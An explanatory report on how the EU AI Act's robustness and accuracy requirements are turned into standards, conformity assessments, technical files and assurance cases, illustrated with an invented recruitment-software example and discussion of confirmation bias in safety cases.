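If a standard sets the tolerance for missed tuberculosis cases, the people who write it decide how many patients may go undiagnosed after a change of scanner. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, and their committee meets in private. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission was failing to make the standard-setting process transparent, accountable and balanced.

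The group based its argument on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in giving people access to them. The group inferred that the rules for making law should also apply to making standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open the committee's minutes and working papers, and improve the balance of interests. It argued that large technology companies had too much influence.

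The Commission replied that standardisation is a private activity driven by the market and consensus, and that industry has much of the necessary expertise. Seven Commission officials follow the committee's work as observers without a vote. The Commission checks each finished standard before citing it, and member states and the European Parliament can object afterwards. The Commission also argued that the court's ruling on access doesn't extend to drafts, minutes or agendas, because a draft has no legal effect.

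In response to the complaint about industry's weight, the Commission cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. According to ETUC, 146 of the 195 eligible participants responded, with no guarantee that they were representative. If 74 of the 146, the smallest possible majority, belonged to those groups, their share of all eligible participants could be anywhere from 38% to 63%, depending on who didn't answer. The "independent" category is also hard to interpret, because the complaint was partly about consultants whose clients are unknown.

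The number of participants may not measure influence well. An expert whose employer pays for several days' work a week can draft more text than a volunteer who attends one meeting a month. The EU tries to correct for this by giving the consumer organisation ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC an average of €366,000 for all their work on standards, not just AI. An association of small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management. The national votes are another check, and they defeated the first draft of EN 18286.

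The Commission's reply is strongest on conflicts of interest. If the committee adopted the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, anyone working for an AI provider would have to leave, and the standards would probably become less practical. But publishing each expert's employer or clients wouldn't exclude anybody. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct restricts participants from revealing each other's identity or affiliation, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

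Drafts have no legal effect, but the committee has already made the technical choices by the time the Commission assesses a standard. The Commission acknowledges that it has no power to interfere with the technical content if the text meets the legal requirements. Its assessment is a weak control over tolerances in particular. Officials can check whether a standard covers every sentence of Article 15(4), but they can't check a tolerance of three points against the Act, because the Act doesn't set one.

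A more practical complaint is that the drafts cost money to read. A small company that wants to comment on the draft about human oversight can order it from DIN for €105.20 or more, and it would need several such documents. The Commission accepts that it must disclose a standard's text once it has cited the standard. By that reasoning, people can now ask the Commission for EN 18286, but free access comes too late for them to influence the content.

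The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account and reviews the substance of their work. But she also stressed how much these standards affect the application of EU law, and suggested several steps towards more openness. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises the decision, and her office announced it on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

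That outcome seems a fair judgement on the Commission's conduct, but the harder question about tolerances remains. Engineers should decide how to simulate a new scanner, but how many missed cases to accept is a value judgement. Laux and colleagues make the same argument about acceptable risk. The committee could write the test methods and leave the pass marks for serious harms to the Commission, which would set them with the member states through common specifications. This would take longer and invite political argument, but elected governments would have to defend the numbers in public.

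### The measurement methods Article 15(2) calls for

A number in a standard is useful only if different laboratories get the same result from the same product. Suppose three laboratories test one X-ray program with "moderate blur" and measure losses of 2.1, 2.9 and 4.0 points. If the standard allows a loss of up to three points, the program passes at two laboratories and fails at the third, although all three followed the instructions.

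Metrology, the science of measurement, has a standard method for this. Experts define the quantity exactly, share reference materials with known properties, and state an uncertainty with every result. Laboratories then measure the same object and investigate why their results differ. For the X-ray program, the definition would include the software and settings that produce the blur. The reference materials would be a protected set of images with confirmed diagnoses and a few reference programs whose losses the laboratories already know. Presumably for this reason, Article 15(2) requires the Commission to work with metrology and benchmarking authorities.

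Tamponi and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't settle what an appropriate benchmark is, or who should create and maintain one. Researchers have filled part of the gap with RobustBench, which covers adversarial attacks on images, and WILDS, a collection of datasets that covers natural shifts such as new populations. Public bodies have mostly supplied frameworks and catalogues. NIST runs a programme to develop measurement methods for AI, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a catalogue of tools and metrics that Tamponi and colleagues describe as out of date.

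Standards bodies have made more progress on measuring accuracy than on measuring robustness. European and international committees are working on evaluation methods for language and computer vision systems, and ISO and IEC have proposed a standard for assessing whether an AI system gives correct results. For robustness, the main addition is ISO/IEC 24029-3, the draft on statistical methods, which does not specify a sample size or a confidence level.

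The Commission also has to write guidelines on applying Article 15. Nolte and colleagues want these to explain how to choose an accuracy measure, use it to assess robustness, and judge consistency over time. The guidelines could be useful before the robustness standard is ready. A trial in which several laboratories tested the same products would be even more useful, because it would show how large a tolerance has to be for a pass or a fail to reflect the product rather than differences between laboratories.

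## What a conformity assessment examines, and who carries it out

Under the AI Act, a recruitment company can judge its own robustness tests sufficient and apply the CE marking without showing the tests to anyone outside the company. A company that sells face recognition may first have to satisfy an independent assessor. The rule depends on the kind of system and, for face recognition, on whether the missing robustness standard is ready in time.

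### Three routes to the CE marking

The independent assessor is a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. Most are private companies. The European Commission's *Article 43* page contains the rules on who needs a notified body, but its paragraph on regulated products predates the 2026 amendment.

| Kind of system | Who carries out the assessment | Effect of a missing harmonised standard |
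|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as recruitment, education and most police uses | The provider | None |
| Biometrics, such as face recognition | The provider or a notified body, whichever the provider prefers | The provider must use a notified body |
| Products under Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices | Usually a notified body, under the product's own law | The provider loses any option to do without a notified body |

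A provider of biometric systems can choose who carries out the assessment only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority, which normally checks products after sale, takes the place of the notified body.

When a standard is missing (the middle column), the provider of recruitment software decides what "appropriate" robustness means and still assesses itself, even though an outside check would be most useful then. The Commission can extend assessment by notified bodies to the other Annex III uses, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

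### Medical devices and other regulated products

AI in regulated products goes through the procedure that the product's own law already requires, plus checks under the AI Act. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026), Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues at Germany's national accreditation body mapped these procedures for every law in Section A. The accreditation body checks whether testing and certification companies are competent.

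Researchers found that many product laws let manufacturers choose an assessment procedure that doesn't cover how the company is run. A notified body could examine an X-ray program closely without checking how the manufacturer tests updates to it. The Commission's draft amendment would have added an audit of the quality management system, but it would also have deleted the clause on examining the technical documentation and carrying out tests. Some manufacturers could then have passed the assessment based only on how their company is run.

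The final amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, requires checks of both the management system and the product, and adds continuing surveillance of the management system. A medical device manufacturer can often still choose which of the two its assessment procedure is based on, but the notified body must examine both for the AI.

EU law exempts most custom-made medical devices from third-party assessment, so AI in them doesn't count as high-risk under Annex I. Jacobs and colleagues point out that the exemption covers custom-made diagnostic software whose errors could kill a patient. They call for an urgent correction, but the amendment doesn't include one.

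Some product laws, including those on toys and radio equipment, let manufacturers avoid using a notified body if they follow harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, they must also follow standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's technical requirements to use this option. Manufacturers therefore cannot use it if there is no standard or common specification for robustness, even if all the other requirements are covered.

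Under the amended article, manufacturers also don't have to choose a third-party assessment "only because" their product includes high-risk AI. This seems to conflict with the condition on standards. The two rules are consistent if manufacturers of such products can avoid a third-party assessment only when they meet that condition.

Different rules apply to the factory saw from earlier sections, because the amendment moved machinery to Section B. Machinery law already requires a third-party assessment for safety functions that rely on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". It is less clear whether this covers a camera model that never changes after sale.

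### Whether enough notified bodies will be ready

The amendment introduced codes that authorities use to record what each notified body may assess. An X-ray program needs a body with codes for both medical devices and systems that process images. The total number of notified bodies is therefore a poor measure of capacity, since bodies qualified only for structured data cannot assess a face-recognition system.

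Bodies already designated under product laws can assess the AI in those products if their authorities have checked that the bodies meet certain requirements of the AI Act. These bodies must apply for designation under the Act itself by 28 January 2028. They can use a single application for both laws if the product law provides for one.

According to the amendment's preamble, this temporary power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it six months before Article 15 applies to medical devices. The binding article sets only a deadline for bodies to submit their applications, so a body could argue that it may keep using the power while its application is pending. If authorities follow the preamble, a backlog of applications in 2028 could keep finished products off the market.

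### What the file must contain

Every route relies on the technical documentation, the file in which the provider shows that its system complies. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents. These items matter most for accuracy and robustness:

- the intended purpose, the version of the system and the hardware it should run on
- the metrics for accuracy and robustness, and why the performance metrics suit this system
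- the test procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible
- the expected overall accuracy, and the accuracy for specific groups of people
- foreseeable unintended outcomes, and any trade-offs made in order to meet the requirements
- the cybersecurity measures
- planned changes to the system, and how it will continue to comply after them
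- the harmonised standards applied or, if there are none, a detailed description of the provider's own solutions
- the plan for monitoring performance after sale

Because a provider must include "all" test reports, one that tested its X-ray program with four kinds of blur and passed with only one has to include all four. Under the entry on trade-offs, the provider should also have to record why it gave up some accuracy for protection against attack, or the reverse.

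The list does not include a tolerance or the reasons for choosing particular perturbations. It requires accuracy figures for groups of people, but not robustness figures. A provider could fill in every heading with the results of an easy test. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which notified bodies have to accept.

### What the provider checks by itself

The self-assessment route is called internal control. *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* contains three checks:

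1. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15.
3. It verifies that the design and development process, and the monitoring after sale, match the documentation.

For these checks, the provider rereads evidence it has already produced and runs no new tests. The same staff may do both jobs. Authorities can ask for the file later, but nobody outside the company has to see it before the product goes on sale. The annex also doesn't require repeated audits like those that notified bodies carry out, so a company could check its management system once and then stop maintaining it.

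### What a notified body can demand

A notified body has much stronger powers. The procedure on the European Commission's *Annex VII* page works roughly like this:

1. The provider applies to a body of its choice and declares that it hasn't made the same application to another one.
2. The body assesses the management system and decides whether to approve it.
3. It examines the technical documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, but only as far as it needs this for its work.
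4. It can require more evidence or further tests from the provider. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
5. As a last resort, it can get access to the trained model and its parameters.
6. It issues a certificate, with conditions if necessary, or refuses and gives detailed reasons. If the training data were inadequate, the provider has to retrain the system before it can apply again.

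For step 5, the body must make a reasoned request and show that it has tried all other reasonable means and that they weren't enough. EU law on trade secrets still applies. These conditions protect providers from assessors who might leak or copy a model, but they work poorly for some robustness checks. A mathematical proof about a neural network depends on the network's exact parameters, so nobody can verify the proof without them.

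The conditions also make it harder to test defences against attack, because evaluators need full knowledge of the model to do this properly. A notified body could reasonably cite this need to justify its request, without first spending months on weaker attacks.

Two notified bodies may still ask for different evidence about the same product. The planned European standard on conformity assessment, prEN 18285, was still in development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité. VDE, a German electrical engineering association that also certifies products, expects the standard to list the types of evidence needed for each requirement.

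### Audits, document reviews and product tests

People use "assessment" for three different activities. An audit of a management system checks whether the company has suitable procedures and follows them. A document review checks whether the evidence in the file supports the provider's claims. A product test checks what the system does with inputs the assessor has chosen.

Suppose the maker of the tuberculosis program says that it loses no more than three percentage points of sensitivity with a new scanner. (The numbers are invented.)

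| Check | What the assessor finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | The company requires a scanner test before every release, and each release the auditor checks has a signed report | Pass |
| Document review | The program finds 90% of cases with the old scanner and 88% with the new one | Pass |
| Product test | With 300 confirmed cases from each scanner, the program finds 270 on the old one and 234 on the new one | Fail |

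The 12-point loss in the product test has a margin of error of about six points either way, so chance can't explain it. The provider had made its "new scanner" images by adjusting the contrast of old ones in software. Its staff followed the procedure and reported the result honestly, but the images lacked the other changes a real scanner makes.

Even a notified body might miss this. Annex VII requires it to run its own tests only if it isn't satisfied with the provider's, so a reviewer who finds the file convincing may never collect new X-rays. The strictest route in the Act therefore doesn't guarantee an independent product test. The most useful question for a reviewer to ask about the documents would be where the test images came from.

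An audit can also miss problems. If the company skipped the scanner test for one release out of 20, an auditor who checks five at random has only a 25% chance of picking that release.

Product tests aren't enough either, because they cover one version at one time. Jacobs and colleagues argue that a one-off inspection is inconclusive for systems that keep learning or whose behaviour is hard to predict, so assessors also need to know how the company deals with unexpected changes. This is a good argument for adding an audit to the test, but not for replacing the test.

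Buyers can easily confuse certification of a company's management system with assessment of its product. An international standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has applied since 2025 to organisations that audit and certify AI management systems. A certificate from such an organisation is evidence about how a company operates, and a hospital shouldn't accept it as proof that an X-ray program works reliably with a new scanner. When European accreditation bodies accredit management system auditors for certain product assessments, they also require knowledge of the product.

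### When a change requires a new assessment

A certificate or self-assessment applies to the system as it was when assessed. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, even if the customer just continues to use the system. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

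Fixing a spelling mistake in a menu clearly doesn't require a new conformity assessment. Replacing the language model inside a recruitment program probably does, because the old robustness results no longer apply to the product. Many updates fall between these two, and the assessment route determines who decides. A provider with a certificate must tell its notified body about any change that could affect compliance. The body then decides whether to carry out a new assessment or add a supplement to the certificate. Under internal control, the provider decides alone. The *Conformity assessment guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, covers the subject.

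Changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial modifications if the provider planned for them in the original file. The file describes how the system and its performance may change, and how the provider will keep the system compliant. Without this exception, such systems would need constant reassessment.

For the recruitment program, the provider might plan to retrain the model every three months on recent CVs. It could commit to releasing a new version only if at least 98% of shortlists stay the same when the page layout changes, and if accuracy falls by no more than one point. The plan also has to specify what the new version is compared with. If each version may be one point less accurate than the last, eight updates over two years could lower accuracy by eight points without breaking the rule. Comparing every version with the original prevents this.

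A provider could also write a plan so broad that almost any change fits it, such as "The model may improve as new data become available." A notified body can reject such a plan, but under internal control the provider approves its own plan, even though it benefits from a broad one.

### Monitoring after sale

A system's performance sometimes falls even though the system hasn't changed, for example because a hospital buys a new scanner. The rules on reassessment don't cover these cases because they apply to modified systems. Providers must therefore collect and analyse information about how their systems perform in use, under a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. They must also report serious incidents to the authorities.

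The European Union's amendment dropped the idea of a compulsory template for these monitoring plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules apply to recruitment software. A voluntary template lets providers adapt their monitoring to the product, but it will also make a vague plan harder to reject.

Notified bodies have some control over monitoring because it is part of the management system they audit. They can also test certified systems during their periodic audits. This is one of the biggest practical differences between the routes. A notified body can run a surprise test on a certified face-recognition system three years after its launch, while the recruitment program will face such a test only if an authority decides to run one.

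### Trials of assessment methods

No provider has yet had to complete an assessment under the high-risk rules, so evidence about how well they work has to come from voluntary methods and trials. One method is the 2023 assessment catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, described earlier. Another is capAI, a procedure that the philosopher Luciano Floridi and others published in 2022. Jacobs and colleagues describe capAI as a framework for organisational governance and putting ethical requirements into practice, and note that it relied on an early draft of the Act.

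Singapore's 2025 Global AI Assurance Pilot paired companies that used generative AI with specialist firms to test real applications. One of its main lessons was that the right tests depend on the context in which a company uses the application. This dependence on context is also the main difficulty with a general European robustness standard.

Methods like these can help assessors ask better questions, but they don't establish how often an assessor would catch a faulty product. Researchers could measure this directly by giving several notified bodies the same X-ray program and file, with a few faults planted in both, and counting how many each body finds. Repeating the test with providers' own compliance teams would show how much independence adds to detection.

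### Self-assessment or independent certification

The simplest argument for self-assessment is that the provider knows its system best and can check it quickly. The provider also has reason to be careful, because the CE marking doesn't protect it from liability if a defective product causes harm. But liability works best when victims can identify the harm, and an applicant whom a program wrongly rejects will rarely learn that the decision was wrong.

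*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest recent case for outside checks. It applies the economist George Akerlof's idea of a "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones and so won't pay extra for a good one. Similarly, a company that spends heavily on making its AI safe can't charge more for it if a careless competitor makes the same claims. A certificate from an independent organisation would let buyers tell the two companies' products apart.

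In a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, 73% thought that companies with better responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good. The survey is small and covers investors rather than customers, but it fits the argument that even motivated buyers can't judge these products.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues also compared ten existing schemes, including laws, standards and labels, and found that none required evidence that an AI system benefits the people it is supposed to serve. They propose voluntary certificates with several tiers, with the higher tiers requiring increasingly strong evidence of good results in use. They rate the AI Act's high-risk rules as "strong" on assurance, which seems generous because most Annex III providers will assess their own systems.

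The proposal has two weaknesses as a way of showing robustness. It is meant to let buyers rank systems by trustworthiness, but any such ranking depends on how much weight each quality gets. Evidence of how a system performs in use also arrives only after people have been exposed to it, so it can't replace testing before sale.

A narrower but stronger argument for more independent testing is that honest developers also make mistakes, as the retests of published defences against adversarial attack showed. A recruitment company under pressure to launch will probably do no better.

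Critics object first to the cost. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendment mainly bought time. Papakonstantinou and colleagues reply that certification can mostly reuse evidence that developers already produce, such as test results and incident records. Their reply is convincing for the largest AI companies, which they use as their example, but a recruitment firm with 15 employees may have little evidence to reuse.

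Expertise is also scarce. An assessor of X-ray software has to understand machine learning, medical imaging and product law, and people who do can often earn more by developing the software. If every Annex III system suddenly needed a notified body, there would probably be long queues or superficial reviews.

The most serious objection is that providers choose and pay their assessors. A notified body that often refuses certificates may lose customers to a more lenient one. National accreditation bodies supervise the assessors' competence and impartiality, and Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose adding public-interest governance and regular checks on whether certifiers reach consistent decisions. These measures help, but they don't remove the commercial incentive to be lenient.

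The 2026 amendment contains a better remedy for a small group of systems. The EU's AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises certain systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and AI built into very large online platforms. If such a system needs a third-party assessment, the Commission gives the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf. The provider still pays, but the notified body has less to gain from pleasing it, because the Commission assigns the work and can take it away if the body does it badly.

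Full certification of every high-risk system would be hard to staff, and self-assessment alone leaves honest mistakes undetected. The Commission could compromise by using its power to extend Annex VII to other uses, since it may extend just "parts" of the procedure. It could let recruitment companies keep auditing their own management systems and reviewing their own files, but require a notified body to test each product on CVs the company has never seen. Notified bodies could use the same protected collection of CVs to test many competing products, reducing the cost for each company.

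## From legal wording to evidence: a worked example

A provider can fill in every heading of the technical file without explaining why the reports together show an "appropriate" level of robustness. An assurance case provides that explanation. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. When the property is safety, engineers usually call it a safety case.

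### The parts of an assurance case

Most ways of writing assurance cases build on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument from the 1950s, as Hawkins explains in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). A very small case for a program that ranks job applications might contain:

- a claim: rewording a CV without changing its content rarely changes whether the program shortlists the applicant
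- the context: one version of the program, used for office jobs in Ireland
- evidence: the results of a test on pairs of CVs
- an argument that links the two: the test CVs resemble the ones employers receive, and the rewordings resemble the ways in which real CVs differ
- a rebuttal: a reason why the claim might be false despite the evidence

Test reports usually leave out the argument, which is often the weak part. Hawkins separates challenges that contradict a claim from those that only undercut the support for it. If 50 real applicants had lost their places after changing a font, that would contradict the claim. If all the test CVs dated from 2019, the claim might still be true, but the test would be a poor reason to believe it.

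In a full case, the developer splits the main claim into narrower claims until each one rests directly on a piece of evidence. Engineers often draw this as a tree of boxes.

### AMLAS

The best-developed method for machine learning is AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Researchers at the University of York published it as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). It has six stages, which run alongside development:

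1. Scoping: work out which of the whole system's safety requirements depend on the model.
2. Requirements: turn these into requirements that a tester can measure. They must always cover both performance and robustness.
3. Data: state how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be, then collect separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. Learning: build the model and record the reasons for the main choices.
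5. Verification: check every requirement, by testing or by proof, using data that the developers have never seen.
6. Deployment: check that the model still meets its requirements inside the finished system, and monitor it in use.

At each stage, the developer fills in a template argument, and together the six arguments form the case. This takes a lot of paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians and counts 34 pieces of evidence from the process.

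The AI Act does not specify how to get from stage 1 to stage 2. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car that is 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians near the crossing "in their correct position". For the model, this means that the box it draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit.

The 10% comes from outside AMLAS, as does the level of acceptable risk, which is based on the performance of an existing system, standards, or the views of experts and users. A later account by the York team, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), lists how to define precise metrics as an open question.

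The later paper also describes several uses of the method, including a wildfire alert system and a program that recommends treatment for sepsis. Monitoring of a prostate cancer tool in use showed that it could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The designers had missed this hazard, so the team had to revisit its hazard analysis.

### Where regulators require assurance cases

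Assurance cases are well established in some industries. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) lists standards or regulations that require them for cars, rail signalling, nuclear power, defence, and oil and gas.

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted global rules for driverless vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as built around a safety case and a safety management system. An earlier report from the same outlet said the draft required manufacturers to submit a structured case with claims, arguments and evidence. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the safety case and management system than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session record on GlobalAutoRegs. UN News' *New global rules clear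 the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the EU, the US, China, Japan, the UK and Canada among the supporters.

AMLAS has a weaker status. It has supported guidance for British defence and the English health service, as well as ISO/PAS 8800, an international document on AI in road vehicles. The AI Act doesn't require an assurance case, and writing one gives no presumption of conformity. But a provider without a harmonised standard has to explain its own solutions in the technical file anyway, and an assurance case is a good way to organise that explanation.

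### The job-application program

The program in this example, its test results and the company that sells it are all invented. The program learned from recruiters' past decisions and suggests a shortlist for each vacancy. AMLAS needs some adapting here because it was written for safety, while the main hazard in recruitment is unfair treatment. Its focus on conventional supervised learning suits this program, but would not suit one built on a large language model.

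| Step | Choice in this example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Legal phrase | "As resilient as possible", in Article 15(4) | Legislators |
| Intended purpose | Suggest a shortlist to a recruiter for office jobs in Ireland | Head of product |
| Operating domain | CVs in English, in PDF or Word format, up to four pages long | Head of product |
| Hazard | A suitable applicant loses a place because of the CV's wording | Risk manager |
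| Perturbations | A new layout, up to five typing errors, a paraphrase, or a newer title for the same job | Risk manager, with recruiters |
| Measure | Percentage of shortlisting decisions that change when the other applicants stay the same | Head of testing |
| Tolerance | Less than 1%, at 95% confidence | Managing director |
| Test | 5,000 different CVs, each with one reworded copy, and 1,250 copies for each kind of change | Head of testing |

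Every row is a judgement, and the company's file should give the name and job title of the person who made it. The legal phrase appears only in the first row, so a lawyer could accept the whole table or dispute any row.

Someone has to check that the four changes the company calls "harmless rewording" are harmless. Replacing "personnel officer" with "HR adviser" is probably harmless, but replacing "secretary" with "executive assistant" may suggest a more senior job. So two recruiters read each pair without seeing the program's decisions, and the testers replace any pair in which either recruiter sees a real difference.

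To set the tolerance, the company first measured existing practice. It gave experienced recruiters original and reworded versions of CVs several weeks apart, and they changed their decision on 3% of the CVs. The company set the limit at 1%, a judgement the managing director justified by pointing out that one program would affect far more applicants than one recruiter.

### The result

| Pairs of CVs | Number | Changed decisions | Measured rate | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Shown to be below 1%? |
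|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5,000 | 35 | 0.70% | 0.93% | Yes |
| Applicants with qualifications from abroad | 500 | 6 | 1.2% | 2.4% | No |
| New job titles | 1,250 | 16 | 1.3% | 1.9% | No |

The upper bounds come from the earlier formula for tests with failures. With 5,000 pairs, the program could have changed up to 38 decisions and still passed. The company planned the first two rows as separate claims, so, strictly speaking, it should use 97.5% confidence for each. That raises the overall bound to 0.97%, but the claim still holds.

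For applicants with qualifications from abroad, the company hasn't shown whether the rate is above or below 1%. If the 35 changes had fallen at random among the 5,000 pairs, this group would have received six or more of them about 13% of the time. The test was also too small, which the head of testing could have calculated before anyone collected CVs. With 500 pairs, the program could pass with at most one change, so it would have had only a 13% chance of passing even if the group's true rate had been 0.7%.

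The last row wasn't a planned claim, but it is a useful clue. It also shows how much the overall result depends on the mix of rewordings. If new job titles made up 70% of them instead of 25%, the same measured rates would give an average of about 1.05%.

More seriously, the measure understates the effect on shortlisted applicants. The program shortlisted only 400 of the 5,000 original CVs. Harmless rewording changed 35 decisions, with 22 applicants losing a place on the shortlist and 13 gaining one. So 5.5% of the shortlisted applicants lost their place, although only 0.7% of all decisions changed. The company needs a second claim, about shortlisted applicants, as well as a minimum level of accuracy.

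### What the company can do about the subgroup

The company could run more tests, but if the group's true rate is 0.7%, it would need roughly 6,000 new pairs for an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 1%. It can't simply add these to the first 500. If the true rate is 1.2%, a larger test would be expensive and would most likely confirm the problem.

The company could spend less by narrowing the program's purpose and stating that it isn't suitable for applicants with qualifications from abroad. But employers don't control who applies, and a busy recruiter will probably upload every CV. AESIA wants providers to include such reasonably foreseeable misuse in their robustness analysis. A sentence in the instructions would therefore have little effect unless the program also detected these CVs and left them unranked.

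A recruiter could then review this group's CVs instead. If 40 of an employer's 400 CVs came from this group, the recruiter would read those 40. Hawkins and colleagues allow for human fallback when developers assign requirements to a model, but warn about automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer too readily. The recruiter should therefore not see how the program would have ranked the CVs. The company would also have to test how reliably the program recognises CVs from this group, and check that these applicants don't wait longer than others for an answer.

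A redesign deals with the cause, if the company can find it. Suppose four of the group's six changes followed a new job title. The company could match every title to a standard list of occupations before the program scores the CVs. It would then have to repeat the whole test with fresh CVs, because the developers have studied the old failures.

The best choice is probably to redesign the program and use human review until the new version passes, this time with enough pairs from the smaller group. An equally careful company might delay the launch instead. The test results don't settle which option is better, because the choice depends on how the harm to some applicants compares with the benefit to employers and to everyone else who applies. The managing director should sign the decision and give reasons.

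The company measured how consistent the recruiters were and how many of the program's decisions changed, then calculated rates from those results. An auditor can repeat these measurements. The company chose everything else, so an auditor can only review its reasons for those choices.

### Confirmation bias

The main objection to assurance cases is that they invite confirmation bias, because someone whose job is to argue that a program is robust will naturally look for evidence that it is. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has made this criticism for years. She adds that companies often write the case after finishing the design, too late for it to improve the product, and treat it as paperwork.

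The best-known example is the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, had missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* presents the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident, but Hawkins quotes Haddon-Cave's finding that a properly prepared case would have saved the aircraft. Both views fit the facts, since a bad safety case can reassure people who would otherwise keep looking for faults.

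One accident can't show how common the problem is. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, regard this bias as a credible concern, but they found very little research on whether safety cases improve safety at all, or whether the same money would do more good elsewhere. Their admission is notable because they work at York, where much of the method originated.

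This bias may affect every kind of assessment, but that doesn't make it any smaller. In a 2014 mailing-list discussion, Ladkin asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs wouldn't suffer from it just as badly. It is fair to ask the same of people who use checklists. A recruitment company that assesses itself wants to pass whatever form the assessment takes, and an assurance case at least sets out its reasoning for others to challenge.

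### Building in the challenge

The usual remedy is to include the arguments against the claim, which engineers call defeaters, in the case itself. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who work on real assurance cases. All used some form of review, and 12 used defeaters. One participant's team had written a safety case for every release of its product. When the team first searched for defeaters, it found about 25 problems it had never noticed, and about 12 of them were hard to fix.

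This is encouraging, but it rests on one team's recollection, and the researchers recruited participants through their own professional contacts. Nobody counted how many problems a second ordinary review would have found.

Hawkins wants developers to look for challenges each time they add a level to the argument, when they can still change the design. He describes five ways to respond, and the recruitment company could use all of them:

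| Challenge | Response |
|---|---|
| Some test CVs may be duplicates, which would make the sample effectively smaller | Rebut it: a search finds no duplicates |
| The 1% limit hides what happens to shortlisted applicants | Change the case: add a separate claim and test for them |
| A paraphrase may have altered the meaning | Add a confidence argument: show how the two recruiters checked the pairs and how often they agreed |
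| Employers may use the program for other kinds of job | Add an operational argument: train the employers' staff and audit how they use it |
| Applicants may start to write differently | Monitor it: compare new CVs with the test set every month |

The search for defeaters has weaknesses too. Diemert and colleagues' participants had no clear rule for when to stop looking. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that, without a systematic process, the search can suffer from confirmation bias. A company can also invent weak objections and rebut them to look thorough. *Defeater Cards* (2026) calls these "confidence-inflating" defeaters. It recommends recording the reasons, assumptions and severity for each defeater, especially when the company dismisses it, so that a reviewer can check the reasoning.

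Some challenges will remain unanswered. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which deals with the most capable AI models, a case isn't complete until each defeater has been either refuted or accepted as a remaining doubt. Accepting a doubt is another judgement, so the case needs to name the person who made it.

A single score for the whole case, such as 86% confidence, would probably be unreliable. Of the 19 practitioners, 13 had a negative opinion of methods that produce such scores, and only two had used one on a real system. Their distrust seems justified, because when two other researchers tried to reproduce published examples of these methods, they mostly failed or got implausible results. The 95% in the recruitment test has a much narrower meaning. It allows for chance in the choice of CVs, but not for a badly chosen measure or rewordings that nobody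 thought of.

Software may help to find objections that a company's own staff would miss. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) examines 171 AI-generated objections, or "defeaters", for two industrial cases, a car's adaptive cruise control and the system that protects CERN's particle accelerator. Reviewers scored each objection on whether it identified a specific flaw, its location and why it mattered. One objection was that a claim relied entirely on a single monitoring system to detect dangerous beam losses. Such a list is an easy way to start, but someone still has to decide which objections are serious.

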